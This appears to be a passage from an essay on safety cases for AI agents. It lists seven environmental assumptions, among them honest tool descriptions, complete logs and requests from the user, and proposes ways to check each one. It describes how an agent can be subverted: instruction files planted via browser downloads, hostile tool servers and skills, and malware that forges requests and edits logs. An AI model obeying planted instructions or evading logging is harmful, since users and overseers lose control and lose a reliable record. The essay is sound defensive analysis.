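| Chrome | Software running under the user's account | No application can defend itself against it | The operating system and the user |

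Each reply makes some sense by itself. A library that secretly edited tool descriptions would be hard to work with, and Chrome can't stop a program that can replace Chrome. But the framework relies on the developer, the protocol relies on the host application, and the host application relies on the user, who is least able to check any of it. MCP's guidance relies heavily on human approval of tool calls, which works badly when a harmful call looks reasonable.

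Two exclusions can each be sensible and still leave a gap when combined. Chromium generally doesn't count tricking someone into an unexpected download as a security bug, because "simply downloading a file is not a security decision", whereas running it is. This was a good rule when a text file did nothing until a person read it. But makers of coding agents designed them to follow instruction files in folders the user had trusted. An agent could therefore follow instructions in a file that a web page had saved to the Downloads folder, if the user had trusted that folder. Similarly, a new permission made previously correct code in Hardy's compiler unsafe.

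Chrome could help close this gap. Chromium's developers say they want to hear about any website that can make Chrome save a file without the usual label for internet downloads, on systems that support such labels. A host application that checked for the label before following an instruction file would therefore rely on something Chrome's developers try to maintain.

Companies can manage browser agents through Chrome's policies, but according to the same guidance, Chromium doesn't generally treat these policies as a security boundary against the computer's own user. ChromeOS is an exception because Chrome is built more deeply into that operating system. A policy could still prevent honest mistakes by staff, but it may not restrain a hostile program on an employee's laptop.

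Threat models also affect which attacks researchers look for. Chrome's reward programme pays only for what Chrome classes as security bugs, so a researcher who depends on rewards has little reason to study attacks that Chrome excludes. Google does pay for serious breaches of the limits on Chrome's agent. A company that offered rewards for attacks through third-party tool servers would probably learn about more of these attacks, but would also receive many reports about servers it can't fix.

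### Seven assumptions and how to check them

The table lists seven environmental assumptions that a safety case for an agent may need. An assumption is "implied" if the argument would fail without it, even if nobody has written it down.

| Assumption | Stated or implied? | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests come from the user | Chrome states that applications must trust whoever is using the account. Implied by any test in which the tester plays the user | A record, kept by the browser or operating system, of which program sent each request; approval on a second device |
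| Tool descriptions are honest and stable | Stated in AutoGen's documentation. Implied when an agent loads descriptions unchecked | Fingerprints can show that a description is stable; honesty needs a careful reviewer |
| The screen has not changed | Implied when an agent acts on an earlier screenshot | A check of the app and the button just before each tap |
| Settings and memory are intact | Partly covered by the draft profile's trustworthy platform. Implied when an agent loads saved files | Fingerprints, a separate account, and a counter that reveals old copies |
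| Credentials are not shared | Implied when a service treats anyone with the key as the agent | A different key for each agent, tokens tied to a private key, and the service's records of use |
| Logs are complete | Tamper-evident logs are a stated aim of Microsoft's. Implied by any argument that relies on monitoring | Comparison with records kept elsewhere, and outside review |
| Deployment matches testing | Anthropic states some differences. Otherwise implied whenever test results support a claim about real use | Repeating some tests on the deployed system, and trying the network limits from inside |

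One of the easier checks is to compare the agent's log with the payment company's list of refunds once a week. The shop's manager could do this in a few minutes without understanding how the agent works. A refund that appears only on the payment company's list would mean that the log is incomplete or that someone else has the key.

The first assumption is harder to check than it looks. Microsoft wants Windows to distinguish an agent's actions from the user's. That would help an investigator work out whether the agent or the user deleted a file, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether the user or a malicious program gave the agent the task.

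Honesty is the hardest to establish, because measuring a description can't show that it is true. Remote attestation has the same limit. Forough and colleagues describe attestation results and records of where data came from as raw material for auditable assurance documents, but warn that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of the agent. Proof that the host application is genuine would therefore support only part of the safety case.

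The assumptions can also fail together, which a safety case may overlook. Suppose the shop estimates a 1% chance each of forged requests, altered settings, stolen credentials and edited logs. If these were independent, the chance of all four would be one in 100 million. But a single malicious program running under the manager's account could do all four, so the real chance might be close to 1%. Several safeguards protect much less than they appear to if the same program can defeat them all.

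Separating the safeguards would reduce this problem. The payment company's records are useful because malware on the laptop can't edit them. A second log on the same laptop, under the same account, would add very little.

### Every safety case has to stop somewhere

A company could reply that no safety case can examine everything. The host application depends on the operating system, which depends on the processor, which depends on the factory that made it. Any tool for checking these things might also be faulty. If the agent's maker had to prove all of this before the shop could issue a $40 refund, it could never release the agent.

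Every evaluation has to stop somewhere, and the Common Criteria accepts this by allowing untested assumptions. But some stopping points are better than others. The Common Criteria gives the example of an operating system that needs a firewall. The operating system's evaluation can assume that the firewall works, and it can reasonably stop there because a separate evaluation can test the firewall. When a host application's maker leaves the evaluation of a tool server to the shop, the tool server usually goes unevaluated because nobody at the shop has the ability to do it.

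The choice should also depend on the claim. If the claim is that the agent resists hostile tool servers, its maker can't assume that all tool servers are honest. The Common Criteria's rule against assuming away a threat would be worth copying. If the claim covers only hostile tickets, the maker can assume honest tool servers, provided the shop can see that assumption.

Whether an assumption is reasonable also depends on how likely an attack is. The shop can reasonably assume that nobody has tampered with its processor, because an attacker is unlikely to go to that trouble to get refunds on kettles. A bank protecting large transfers might need to examine the same assumption. Both should allow for someone installing a hostile skill or tool server, because attackers have already published them in ordinary registries.

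Stating assumptions has drawbacks. A list of 80 would be accurate but useless to most customers, and a company might publish one mainly to have something to point to after an accident. It would be more helpful to list only the assumptions that a customer could break by accident, for example by connecting a new tool server, letting two agents share a key or turning off approvals.

Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) already does something similar for models. It bases its argument on Claude Opus 4 and sets conditions for extending that argument to later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. An agent's maker could set conditions for the environment in the same way. The host application would detect when the staff connected the note-taking server, and could notify them that the published test results no longer applied to their agent.
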